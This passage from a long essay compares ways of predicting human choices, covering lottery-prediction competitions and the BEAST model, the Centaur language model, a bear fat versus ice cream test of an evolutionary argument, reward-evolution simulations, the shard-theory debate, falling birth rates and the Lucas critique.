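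Decisions made in advance are also informative. A volunteer who joins a lifeboat crew has had time to think, and usually knows the dangers better than a passer-by does. In the LessWrong thread, multifoliaterose admitted that someone who needed the heart transplant might well take it, but said they would press a button now to commit themselves to declining. This resembles the walker who takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. The critic replied that people can also commit themselves to mistaken ideas about their own values. They can, but if they keep the commitment after getting accurate information, taking time to reflect and experiencing the danger, the critic needs independent evidence of a mistake.

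All these tests assume that informed, calm and repeated choices are a better guide to a person's preferences than hasty ones. No observation can prove this, and someone who rejects it can still call every rescue an error. The critic could not consistently reject it, however, because the critic had described people's values as what would remain once they had resolved the conflicts between their drives.

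The same tests can also show the opposite error. A man who stays on the bank because he is terrified, and who wishes for years that he had gone in, may have acted against his preferences. In that case, the drive for self-preservation, which the critic offered as evidence of what people really value, would have caused the mistake.

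## Predicting behaviour from large records of choices

We can predict how many people will attempt a rescue without deciding whether earlier rescuers acted on their preferences. With enough records of past choices, a computer can find patterns and extend them to new cases. If this works well, evolutionary theory, like other theories, may add little to predictions of behaviour.

Researchers have tested the idea most thoroughly on choices between lotteries, which they can describe in a few numbers and vary freely. For example, people might choose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points, otherwise nothing.

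### The choice prediction competitions

In 2015 and 2018, Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and other researchers ran open competitions, known as CPC15 and CPC18, to predict such choices. Entrants received a set of problems along with the share of people who had picked each option. They built models to predict the shares in new problems, whose results the organisers withheld until the deadline.

CPC18 used 270 problems and kept 60 for the final test (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019, *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*). The problems included 14 well-known cases in which people depart from simple rational rules. Participants faced each problem 25 times, and after the first five choices they began to see what both options had paid. In some problems, participants did not see the probabilities.

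Twenty teams submitted models. Seven combined machine learning with psychological theory, and one of these won. A purely psychological model came second and was not significantly worse. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th, significantly behind the winner.

The organisers also expressed accuracy as an "equivalent number of observations", which is roughly how many people's choices on a problem we would have to average to predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. The winner scored 23.7, the psychological model 22.7 and the entry without theory 15.2. So the best model was very useful for problems nobody had faced yet, but putting the actual problem to 30 people and averaging their choices would have given better predictions.

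### How BEAST works

The top two entries both relied on BEAST, a psychological model whose name stands for "best estimate and sampling tools". In this model, a person chooses lottery A over lottery B if

(best estimate of A − best estimate of B) + (sampled value of A − sampled value of B) + noise > 0

The best estimate is the person's estimate of a lottery's average payoff. The sampled value is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines, and *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) sets their number at three. The person can imagine them in four ways, which have different effects on the choice between a certain 3 and an 80% chance of 4:

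- Drawing outcomes at their true odds barely favours either option. A single draw usually pays 4, but the average of three draws beats 3 only about half the time, because one zero pulls it down to 2.67.
- Treating every outcome as equally likely favours the certain 3, since the lottery then seems to be worth 2.
- Considering only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss also favours the certain 3, which is always a gain.
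- Expecting the worst favours the certain 3 again, since the lottery may pay nothing.

The lottery pays more on average, 3.2 compared with a certain 3, but the certain amount looks better in three of the four ways of imagining the lottery. BEAST therefore predicts that many people will take the certain amount.

Prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of risk, assumes that people understand and believe the stated odds but give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. Plonsky and colleagues compared it with BEAST on choices people made before receiving any feedback. This should have put BEAST at a disadvantage, because it came from research on how people respond to feedback. But BEAST predicted choices as well as about 15 observations would, and the best version of prospect theory as well as about 7. BEAST's settings came from a wider set of problems, which may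 have helped. The ranking also depends on the lotteries, because prospect theory does well on sets that researchers constructed systematically by hand.

### Training a network on invented choices

Machine learning can find patterns that theorists have missed, but it usually needs many examples. An algorithm given a list of payoffs and probabilities must first learn that a prize matters more when it is more likely. On CPC15's problems, four standard algorithms typically missed the true share of choices by 23 to 27 percentage points, while BEAST missed by about 10.

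In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) generated about 100,000 new problems like those in CPC15 and 85,000 like those in CPC18, and used BEAST to predict how people would choose in each. They trained a neural network to reproduce these predictions, then trained it further on the much smaller set of real choices. In this second stage they changed the network only slightly at each step, so that it kept most of what it had learned from BEAST. The first stage works like a prior, which training on the human data then adjusts.

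The table gives the mean squared error of each approach, with the typical miss in percentage points in brackets.

| Model | CPC15 | CPC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard machine learning, given only the lotteries | 0.055 to 0.074 (23 to 27) | Not reported |
| BEAST | 0.0099 (9.9) | 0.0070 (8.4) |
| Competition winner | 0.0088 (9.4) | 0.0057 (7.5) |
| Best other hybrid of BEAST and machine learning | 0.0070 (8.4) | 0.0068 (8.2) |
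| Network trained first on BEAST's choices | 0.0053 (7.3) | 0.0048 (6.9) |

To test whether the head start still mattered when data were plentiful, Bourgin and colleagues collected nearly 243,000 choices on 13,006 problems. When they trained on 1% of the available problems, about a hundred, the network that started with BEAST had an error of 0.016 and the one that started from scratch had an error of 0.039. When they used all the training problems, the errors were almost identical, at 0.00945 and 0.00947. Like the theory about Ann, the prior lost its influence as data accumulated.

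Later work found that a model combining behavioural theory with machine learning can keep its advantage when data are plentiful, so theory may be more than a substitute for data. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the published version of the competition paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested the CPC18 winner, now named BEAST-GB, on two large datasets. It predicted more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data.

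BEAST-GB also predicted choices in new experimental settings better than the results of other experiments did. Bronevetsky (2025), who summarised a talk Plonsky gave under the same title, gives a plausible reason. Any single experiment has quirks in its design and participants, and a model trained on many problems averages some of them out.

The theory was much less useful when people read about lotteries in words. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, used 1,000 choices between descriptions without exact numbers, such as an option that "may seem appealing for its consistency". They trained GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, on 900 choices and tested it on the other 100, where its error was 0.0121. Adding 20,000 invented choices based on BEAST left the error almost unchanged, at 0.0123, while adding fewer than a thousand real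 choices between numerical lotteries reduced it to 0.0110. A model that used only features derived from BEAST had a much larger error, 0.0395. Hybrids still did best on numerical lotteries, so BEAST's advantage seems to depend on people seeing the kind of problem it models.

### How much is left to predict?

A model that misses by 7 percentage points may have overlooked something about people, or it may already be as accurate as the available information allows. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a way to tell the difference:

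completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The naive error comes from a simple rule, such as guessing at random. The lowest achievable error comes from the best possible rule that uses the same information as the theory. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate this lowest error with a lookup table, which predicts that people will respond to each problem as others responded to it. This requires many responses to every problem.

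In one example, 179 students in Zurich stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. Predicting that each answer would equal the lottery's average payoff gave a squared error of 103.81, and the lookup table reduced this to 65.58. Expected utility theory, the traditional economic account of risk, had an error of 99.67, so it was (103.81 − 99.67) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 11%, complete. Prospect theory had an error of 67.38, so it was 95% complete.

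A score of 95% does not mean that prospect theory predicted individual students well. Even the lookup table left 63% of the naive error, because it made one prediction per lottery and students' answers to the same lottery differed. As with Ann, much better predictions require information about the individual, such as answers to other lotteries.

Completeness also depends on the task. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the best theory they tested of how people make up random coin tosses was only 24% complete. A model of how people play unfamiliar games scored 67% on one set of games and 97% on another, where one option was clearly best against an opponent who played at random. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several tasks where economic models are nearly complete, including predicting average cooperation in a repeated game. But in *Capturing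 the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues trained a network on over 90,000 decisions in a much wider range of games, and it predicted choices better than the leading theories, which had evidently missed some patterns. In his talk, Plonsky put BEAST-GB's completeness at 96.2%, which leaves little room for improvement on lotteries of the kind he studied.

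A theory flexible enough to fit any data would also score close to 100%. Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether prospect theory did well because it was right or because it was flexible. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes one remedy, called "restrictiveness", which measures how well a theory fits made-up data. A theory that fits made-up data as easily as real data deserves less credit for fitting the real data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes another, a version of completeness that scores the whole range of predictions a theory makes before anyone tunes it to the data. Evolutionary explanations, such as those of parental grief, especially need such checks.

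### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues studied much more than lotteries in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and did. The experiments involved gambling, memory, learning and planning, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict the participants' choices and named the result Centaur.

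The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. For each choice, Centaur used the instructions and the participant's earlier choices to assign a probability to every option. Converted into probabilities, the reported scores mean that Centaur typically gave 64% to the option the person picked. Specialised psychological models typically gave 57%, and Llama without the extra training gave 56%. Centaur did better than the specialised models in every comparison but one.

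Llama's score is striking because nobody had trained it specifically to predict these participants. But it had learned from text full of people describing what they and others do, which gave it a great deal of evidence about human behaviour, though little explicit theory.

Predicting the choices of new participants in a familiar experiment is a fairly easy test, so the researchers also changed the experiments. In one from Centaur's training data, participants pick a spaceship, which usually flies to a particular planet, and then ask an alien there for treasure. When the researchers replaced the spaceships with flying carpets, Centaur typically assigned a probability of 60% to the option the participant chose, compared with 54% for the specialised model. Centaur had also been trained on choices between two slot machines and among more than three, but never among exactly three. With three machines,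 it assigned 66% to the chosen option, while the specialised model assigned 38%, only slightly better than guessing. On logic problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, the figures were 19% for Centaur and 15% for Llama.

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants came mostly from rich Western countries, and that the data lack details such as age and personality. Centaur can learn about a person from their earlier choices in an experiment, but its success is little evidence of how well it would predict choices in societies like those in Henrich's study.

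### Behaviour without cognition

Outside psychologists praised the study's methods and dataset in heise online's *Study*, but many cognitive scientists objected to what Binz and colleagues concluded from it. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms for how people think. A theory of memory, for instance, rules out patterns such as memories becoming easier to recall over time, but Orr and colleagues say Centaur could reproduce even that pattern.

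Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur predicted people's responses in some economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial player's responses with only 35%. The finished model therefore does not predict everything equally well, but this does not answer the objection, because a language model trained on the artificial player's choices might have learned to predict those instead.

Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur has 70 billion adjustable numbers, or about 7,000 for every choice in the data. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Binz and colleagues kept the original numbers fixed and trained an additional 0.15%, or about ten per choice. But ten per choice is still enough to fit many accidental patterns, so tests on new people and new tasks matter more than Centaur's fit to its training data.

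It is harder to tell whether Centaur can adapt when tasks change. Orr and colleagues say it largely cannot adapt to an additional task because it stops learning once training ends. The results with carpets and three slot machines count against the strongest form of this claim, although both tasks closely resemble ones in the training data. Orr and colleagues also say that its training was so extensive that it is hard to tell what is new to it. Many of the original participants saw pictures or responded under time pressure, whereas Centaur read a text version that the researchers had not given to people.

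Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, reused the task with spaceships and aliens. They gave other language models information about how the task works, without training them on it, and some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur. Language models without such training also closely matched human brain activity. If several quite different systems can fit the same behaviour, a good fit is good evidence that they can predict behaviour on this task, but weak evidence that any of them works like a human mind.

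Binz and colleagues partly anticipated these criticisms in the original paper, where they describe turning Centaur into a theory as work still to do and give an example of how Centaur might help. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated a possible explanation, that people count the positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not, and found people siding with a more reliable expert against the majority. When they revised the rule to weigh both considerations, it fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and was simple enough for a person to understand.

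Explaining how people combine ratings is progress, although, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, it cannot show which of their choices were mistakes.

### A contest between evolution and data

The theories that improved these predictions were psychological, not evolutionary. BEAST grew out of earlier observations of how people and animals learn from experience, and its creators fitted its parameters to people's choices. It did not come from an evolutionary argument, though a theorist could suggest that expecting the worst kept our ancestors alive. The competitions therefore show that data predict choices better when researchers combine them with a good summary of earlier data, but not whether reasoning from natural selection could supply an equally useful one.

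A direct contest could use CPC18's rules, with problems that ask people to give up money so that a relative receives a larger sum. An entrant relying on evolutionary theory could use Alger and Weibull's weight κ, which is ½ for full siblings and ¼ for half-siblings, to predict that a typical person will give up £10 if a full sibling would receive more than £20, or a half-sibling more than £40. The entrant would struggle to give a figure for strangers, because nobody knows what κ to use for them.

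The organisers would need several kinds of entrant:

- Evolutionary theorists would use evolutionary theory alone, and would publish their numbers and derivations before anyone ran the experiment.
- Behavioural forecasters would see choices by 10, 100 or 1,000 people in other problems, but would use no evolutionary theory.
- A third group would use both, to show whether the theory adds anything to the data.
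- Ordinary people would guess without data or theory. Beating these guesses is the best sign that the theory contributed something beyond everyday experience.

A predicted threshold of £20 is not enough to predict how many people will help at £15 or £25, because that also depends on how consistently people choose and how much they differ from one another. The organisers could give all entrants the same estimate of this variation, taken from unrelated choices. They should also invite several evolutionary teams to work separately. If the teams' predictions varied widely, the success of the best one would be weak evidence for the theory, since one of them could easily have come close by luck.

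It would make sense to score predictions separately for the average person, differences between individuals, and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Evolutionary theory is most likely to do well at predicting the average person when the behavioural forecasters have few data, and at predicting behaviour in conditions unlike any in their records. Expressing its score as an equivalent number of observations would make the result easy to interpret. If the evolutionary prediction for siblings scored 5, asking ten people would be more informative than the theory.

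The two choice prediction competitions were not contests of this kind, and the earlier tests of evolutionary predictions were only partial ones. The Canadian grief study did not compare the evolutionary prediction with a forecast based on other data about parents. Oprea and Robalino's experiment on shared risk compared evolutionary predictions mainly with standard economic theory, not with a forecast from people's earlier choices. Someone may have run a fuller contest, but none has become standard evidence in this dispute.

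## What a model of the causes of behaviour would need to contain

A team that relied on evolutionary theory alone would find some predictions much harder than others. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine aliens who know which selection pressures shaped our ancestors but have never seen what people eat today. The aliens might work out that humans would crave energy and salt, and predict a taste for bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but they would not predict ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares devised the example to argue that AI developers may know how they trained a system without knowing what preferences it will have.

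*I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) describes a blogger's test of the aliens' recipe. The blogger served rendered bear fat with honey and salt flakes to about ten people at a writing residency. Six of them rated it 10, 9, 10, 7, 8 and 7 out of 10. In the same order, they rated ice cream 10, 10, 7, 9, 6 and 9. Both foods averaged 8.5.

The blogger acknowledged that everyone in the survey had chosen to try bear fat, that the snack was a novelty, and that they compared it with ice cream from memory. Yudkowsky suspected that some admirers were keen to prove him wrong. Six such ratings can't show that people like the two foods equally, but they suggest that the aliens made a reasonable guess about taste.

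### Why shops sell ice cream

Which foods are sold depends on how easily they can be produced as well as how they taste. Readers of the post pointed out that bears are dangerous, breed slowly and don't live in herds, so nobody could farm them like cows. Many bears also eat meat, and each step up the food chain loses roughly nine-tenths of the energy. A cow can be milked for fat for years without being killed. Aliens who considered farming would expect humans to get their fat from milk and their sugar from plants, instead of from bears and honey.

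Digestion narrows the possibilities further. One reader argued that a bowl of pure fat makes people feel sick, whereas cream contains fat as droplets in water, which is easier to digest. Another reader had often drunk 150 ml of olive oil and found it fine when sipped over 45 minutes, so people seem to differ. The aliens' original recipe also called for raw bear fat, and raw meat from a wild animal can carry parasites. Most people find raw meat disgusting until they learn to trust it, as many Germans have with the raw pork they eat on bread.

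Some simple theories of human preferences can be ruled out without a model of what causes behaviour. If people wanted as much fat and sugar as they could get, they would prefer a half-and-half mixture of honey and animal fat to ice cream, because the mixture has about twice the sugar and five times the fat. Our ancestors had both ingredients. In one experiment, people liked ice cream best when it was about 15% sugar and 15% fat.

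Such reasons are easy to find once we know the answer. One reader asked whether anyone could make an equally specific prediction about something they didn't already know. The reader who had raised digestion replied that this was the wrong exercise, because the explanations came from looking at farms and stomachs as they are now, and there was no need to ignore those facts and reason forward from the distant past.

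That reply concedes much of the case for prediction from evolution alone, but it also suggests how to predict better. Selection pressures suggest something fatty, sweet and salty, which fits maple-glazed bacon as well as ice cream. Facts about farming make dairy products more likely, and freezers make frozen ones possible. Even then, the aliens could not say whether people would prefer ice cream, milkshakes or frozen yoghurt. A theorist can therefore improve a prediction by adding causes or making the target less specific. Predicting that people will like some mixture of fat and sugar requires little beyond evolutionary theory. To predict that vanilla ice cream will outsell bear fat, a theorist also needs several kinds of fact about the modern world.

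### Seven components

A causal model must contain at least the following components to predict what a particular person will do. The examples concern Ann, who is standing in front of an ice cream kiosk.

| Component | What it adds | Data that would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Innate drives and bodily states | Why she enjoys sugar and fat, and enjoys them more when hungry | Newborns' reactions to tastes; hormone levels; choices before and after meals |
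| A learning process | How quickly pleasure or nausea changes what she wants | Experiments that follow choices after rewards and punishments |
| Individual experience | That her grandmother bought her pistachio, or that prawn ice cream once made her ill | Life histories; studies that follow people for years |
| Beliefs | That she thinks the sorbet contains no milk | Questions; changes in her choice when she gets new information |
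| Culture and technology | That there are freezers and kiosks, and that adults may eat ice cream in the street | Market and historical records; comparisons of societies; migrants |
| Reflection | That she gave up dairy after thinking about how farmers treat cows | Interviews before and after people hear arguments; commitments and whether they last |
| Links between means and ends | That she would want a new sugar-free version because she wants to protect her teeth | Asking why; breaking the link and seeing whether the want disappears |

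The components overlap and affect one another. For example, Ann's experience depends on what her culture offers, and her beliefs help determine what she learns from that experience. A reader of the bear-fat post described feeling dreadful after bingeing on sweets while trying to lose weight. The reader never ate those sweets again and came to find frosting disgusting. Someone who knew only that humans evolved to like sugar would have predicted the binge but not the disgust. Knowing about the learning process and this reader's experience makes the change understandable.

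Culture is especially hard to model because its effects depend on the order of events. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the movement against slavery. They think Christian belief in the equality of souls played an important part, and may have spread partly because it gave Christians a reason to send missionaries abroad. To foresee modern values, the aliens would have to predict that humans would argue, which arguments would spread, and when. Christians also defended slavery, so this account is open to dispute. But if even part of it is right, the measured differences between societies can't all result from their present living conditions.

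Links between means and ends let a model predict preferences for things nobody has met before. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin. We have never seen how this cousin behaves around scorpions, but we can be confident that the cousin doesn't want one in the bedroom, because it would threaten other things that nearly everyone wants.

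De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for such cases:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here V(o) is how much a person wants an outcome o, and r(o) is how much they want it for its own sake. Impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of another outcome x. The symbol Σ means we add up these differences for every outcome o affects.

Suppose Ann counts having flu as −100 and not having it as 0, and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss from flu would fall from 10 to 4, so the vaccine's impact is 6. If a sore arm counts as −1, she values the vaccination at 5 and gets it. If she learns that she is already immune, the impact is zero, the vaccination's value falls to −1, and she doesn't get it.

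Someone whose model only recorded Ann's yearly visits to the clinic might conclude that she likes vaccinations and predict another visit. De Font-Reaulx accepts that statistical methods work well where precedents are plentiful, as when Spotify recommends songs, but they have nothing to generalise from when an outcome has no precedent. To use the formula, someone still has to find out how much Ann dislikes flu and what she believes about the vaccine.

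### How the best drives depend on the learner

A theorist probably can't derive the innate drives from selection alone and leave the rest to observation. Robson argues that nobody has enough children to learn from, which explains why selection would produce many desires besides the desire for offspring. In computer simulations, which desires are most useful also depends on how the creature learns.

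Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put a simple learning program in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The program's fitness rose by one for each time step on which it was not hungry. Water did not add to fitness, but the program could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The program started with no information about any of this and learned by trial and error to obtain whatever the researchers had set as its reward. They tried 3,240 sets of rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

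The best set of rewards penalised thirst for its own sake, instead of rewarding only what raised fitness. The program that used it received −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. Every set of rewards that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered. The best was 0.04, and some programs with other rewards spent so much time avoiding thirst that they ate too little.

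In another experiment, the food was in boxes and escaped unless the program ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the program's life. The best rewards penalised a half-open box less than a closed one, so the program spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes for their own sake. By the time food appeared, it had already learned to open boxes, which helped it get the food. An observer who saw only the first half of its life would have seen behaviour that did nothing for fitness.

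*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes a case where rewarding fitness alone was disastrous. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the bird could see a worm only on reaching it. The bird planned its route from past experience but wrongly assumed that worms would reappear where it had found them before.

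Over 10,000 steps, a simulated bird rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate 1.1 worms on average, while one that moved at random ate 60.5. The best bird ate 408.7, and its rewards gave almost seven times as much weight to doing something it had not done recently as to eating. This kind of curiosity made up for its poor understanding of where worms appear. A learner with a full view of its surroundings and enough time in a stable world could have found the best behaviour from a reward for eating alone.

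A theorist who knew everything about the worms and corridors but not the bird's mistaken assumption would have had no reason to predict this much curiosity. We face the same problem with human drives, because we can't test our ancestors' learning abilities. The simulations are simple, though. The researchers chose what the rewards could respond to, counted eating as fitness, and searched through possible rewards instead of letting a population evolve.

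Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated the evolution of creatures that gained energy by eating and lost it by moving. Creatures with more energy lived longer and had more offspring, which inherited their parent's rewards with random changes. A reward for eating evolved reliably from random starting points. Some populations evolved a slight dislike of moving, as one would expect when movement uses energy, but others evolved a strong liking for it.

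When the researchers added a less nutritious food or a poisonous one, the rewards for these were less stable than the reward for normal food. This fits Sober and Steel's finding that strong, steady selection makes the starting point matter less. Evolutionary theory should therefore best predict the preferences that most affect survival, such as hunger, which are also the least surprising. It may not be able to predict whether people enjoy a long walk.

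### How much do the genes specify?

Theorists also disagree about how much genes determine what adults want. Turner (2022) argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes can't directly make people afraid of death. Children have to learn what death is, and nobody can say in advance which brain cells will come to represent it, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects the thought of death and responds with fear. By the same reasoning, they can't specify circuits that detect thoughts about family or about cheating on a partner.

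The senses are different, because the nerve cells leading from the eye develop in predictable places, so a circuit that responds to babyish faces with pleasure would be possible. Turner and Quintin Pope have developed this idea into shard theory. They hold that genes supply fairly crude rewards and a capacity to learn, and that people acquire most of their values from experience.

Turner cites people born blind as evidence against the idea that an inherited circuit could find the concept of a person in much the same part of everyone's brain. Turner says their brain areas develop in a very different arrangement, yet they still care about others. Turner put the chance that genes directly detect several interesting kinds of thought at about 3%, after earlier estimates of 4% and 8%. Research on the fear of snakes fits the argument. Some psychologists now think that humans inherit a tendency to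 notice snake-like shapes rather than the fear itself, and that this tendency makes the fear easy to learn.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks this leaves far too little to evolution. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he points out that genes build spines and hearts without being able to inspect the result. Variants that happen to build a better spine spread through the population, and he sees no reason motives should be different. The comparison shows that selection can produce complex things without foresight, but it doesn't answer Turner's point about location, since a learned concept, unlike a spine, may not form in the same place in everyone.

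Miller's other argument comes from twin studies. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, covering more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49. Twins' shared upbringing typically had a negligible effect. Many of the traits were physical, but Miller reports that political, religious and moral values are also moderately heritable. He adds that some traits, including intelligence, become more heritable as children grow up, whereas he would expect them to become less heritable if experience gradually mattered more and genes less.

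Heritability measures how much genes contribute to differences between people, so these figures don't settle how people's shared motives develop. One reader agreed with Miller that values are largely genetic but told him that his statistic could not support that claim. Shard theory's developers replied that they already expected genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, and that their theory is about how genes have this effect. For example, someone born with a slightly stronger response to praise could have different experiences and end up with different politics, even if there is no gene for politics.

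Jan Kulveit challenged Turner's essay more directly in a comment. Living things regulated their temperature, energy and growth long before they had complex brains. When such brains evolved, selection could connect them to these older systems through signals from the body. Genes don't need to specify what food looks like if they can supply an unpleasant signal when energy runs low, because the brain will learn which objects stop the signal. Kulveit thinks genes could steer people towards sex and love for relatives in a similar way.

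Turner accepted much of this but did not see how it explained love for family. Imprinting, which another commenter raised, may help explain it. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is nearly always its mother. The gosling needs only a crude detector that works on its first day, and it learns the details. The method can go wrong, as when a gosling follows a person.

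The two sides are closer than Miller's term for shard theory, "blank slate", implies. Both accept inherited signals and a great deal of learning, but they disagree about how many signals there are and how specific they are. Another commenter's rough guess is that describing our innate rewards might take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. If these guesses are anywhere near right, a theorist who knew every innate drive could not predict a person's behaviour without also working out what that person had learned. Finding the drives also requires observing newborns, people with unusual senses, and children growing up in different conditions.

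### Defining values through evolution

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley proposes defining human values as evolved motives. These include the moral intuitions that nearly all humans share because they inherit the same psychological mechanisms, and simpler tastes, such as the liking for flowers, seashores and a temperature of about 24°C. He acknowledges that the post's predictions become unreliable in new conditions.

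The definition can include responses to circumstances. Suppose people who grow up in a threatened society give more weight to social unity and less to individual freedom. If that tendency is an adaptation, Dearnaley would count it as a human value, even though the people it affects would disagree about politics. Where they disagree for other reasons, the definition doesn't rank their views.

Readers objected that a list of shared evolved values leaves out most of what people argue about. If the values that affect public life divide people roughly in half, the list will contain little about those values. Readers also objected that an evolved value need not be good. Our ancestors probably cared much more about their own group than about outsiders, so the list might favour tribalism over concern for all of humanity.

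Dearnaley replied that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as one's tribe, and that our willingness to revise values that no longer serve us is itself evolved. That may be so, but the revision then depends on facts about nuclear weapons and, in large part, on how people reason about them. We can't predict what people will conclude just from knowing that humans evolved to reflect. The same difficulty came up in the LessWrong thread, where the critic hoped that people would reach similar values regardless of the order in which they met the arguments.

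Under Dearnaley's proposal, psychologists would still test the theoretical predictions by ordinary methods, and geneticists might look for their inherited basis. The proposal is best understood as a rule for deciding which preferences to count. An investigator following it could ignore a preference that only a few people have, such as multifoliaterose's wish to decline a transplant, but the rule could not show that multifoliaterose lacked it.

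### Contraception and falling birth rates

A causal model takes far more work to build than a summary of past choices, so it needs to predict behaviour better in at least some conditions. New conditions are the obvious ones to test. Contraception is a good test because it quickly changed the consequences of the sex drive, which is very old, and selection had no time to respond.

Birth rates contradict the crude evolutionary prediction that people try to have as many surviving children as they can. If they did, families should have grown as food and medicine improved. Instead, the total fertility rate in the United States fell from about 3.7 children per woman in 1957 to about 1.7 in 1976. South Korea's rate in 2023 was 0.72, far below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population steady.

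A better evolutionary prediction starts from people's drives. Ancestral people who wanted sex and loved the children they had would have left descendants even without a strong prior wish for children. Once reliable contraception separates sex from pregnancy, we should expect people to keep having sex but have fewer children. This prediction is right about the direction of change, and a theorist could have made it before the pill went on sale in 1960. But the theorist could not have worked out from the drives alone whether the average would settle at three children, two or fewer than one.

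People with different preferences can also leave identical records of behaviour. In an invented example, two couples both value their sex life at 10, but one values another child at 4 and the other at −4. If they can avoid pregnancy only by giving up sex, sex and another child together are worth 14 to the first couple and 6 to the second, so both accept the combination and have large families. No record of their behaviour, however long, would reveal that they differed. When contraception arrives, only the first couple has another child. A researcher could have learned of the difference earlier by asking them how many children they wanted.

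Even without modern contraception, couples had ways to limit their families, including late marriage and withdrawal, so birth records give some evidence about how many children they wanted. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, and American women had only a little over two children each in the mid-1930s, long before the pill. Contraceptive technology therefore can't fully explain the decline in family size. A useful model would also include child deaths, the cost of raising a child, women's education and work, and what people thought of small families. Researchers had to measure these effects in living populations.

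Whether a condition is new depends on the records available. Someone with only English data from 1800 would have had little basis for expecting small families, but someone who also had later French data could have guessed that other countries might follow France. A large enough summary of past choices can therefore predict some major changes, if similar changes have already happened elsewhere.

Contraception has also changed what selection favours. A strong wish for children now makes a large difference to how many a person has, but it mattered less when sex usually led to children. If the wish is partly heritable, selection should make it more common. How fast this happens depends on how heritable the wish is and how much culture changes in the meantime. Selection would take generations to produce an effect that a change in housing costs might hide within a few years.

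### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued against using past patterns of behaviour to predict the effects of a new policy. People adapt to the policy they live under, so if it changes, they will adapt again and the old pattern may disappear.

Inflation is the standard example. Suppose prices occasionally rise faster than anyone expected. A baker sees bread prices going up, mistakes this for greater demand for bread and hires an assistant. In the records, unemployment will fall when inflation rises. A government might then try to create jobs by keeping inflation high. But bakers would come to expect it, realise that their costs were rising too, and stop hiring, so the government would have higher inflation without the extra jobs.

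Lucas wanted economists to model what a policy does not change, which he took to be people's tastes and the available technology, and then work out how people would respond to the policy. The study of Danish car taxes followed this approach.

The same argument applies to where preferences come from. A tax on cars probably won't change how much people enjoy driving. But a child who grows up among small families may come to want a small family, so contraception can eventually change people's tastes as well as their behaviour. A model that treated the wish for children as fixed would then fail for the reason Lucas gave. A better model would start from something the change doesn't affect, such as the way children pick up expectations from the families around them.

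Evolutionary theory has an advantage over surveys and records of choices for predicting behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, because it identifies evolved drives, which are among the safest things to hold fixed. These drives change very slowly, and no invention can alter the selection pressures of 50,000 years ago. But the drives that a theorist can identify with confidence are mostly broad and leave a wide range of behaviour open. For example, aliens who knew about the human taste for fat and sugar could have relied on it surviving the invention of the freezer, but they would not have foreseen ice cream.

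Lucas's argument explains why a summary of past choices can fail when conditions change, but it does not show that a causal model will be right. A model with the wrong causes can also fail, and its errors are sometimes larger.

### The price of each component

Every component in the table has to come from observation. An experiment to measure how quickly people learn can take an afternoon, but finding out how childhood affects what adults want may take decades. Beliefs change from week to week, so old data on them can mislead.

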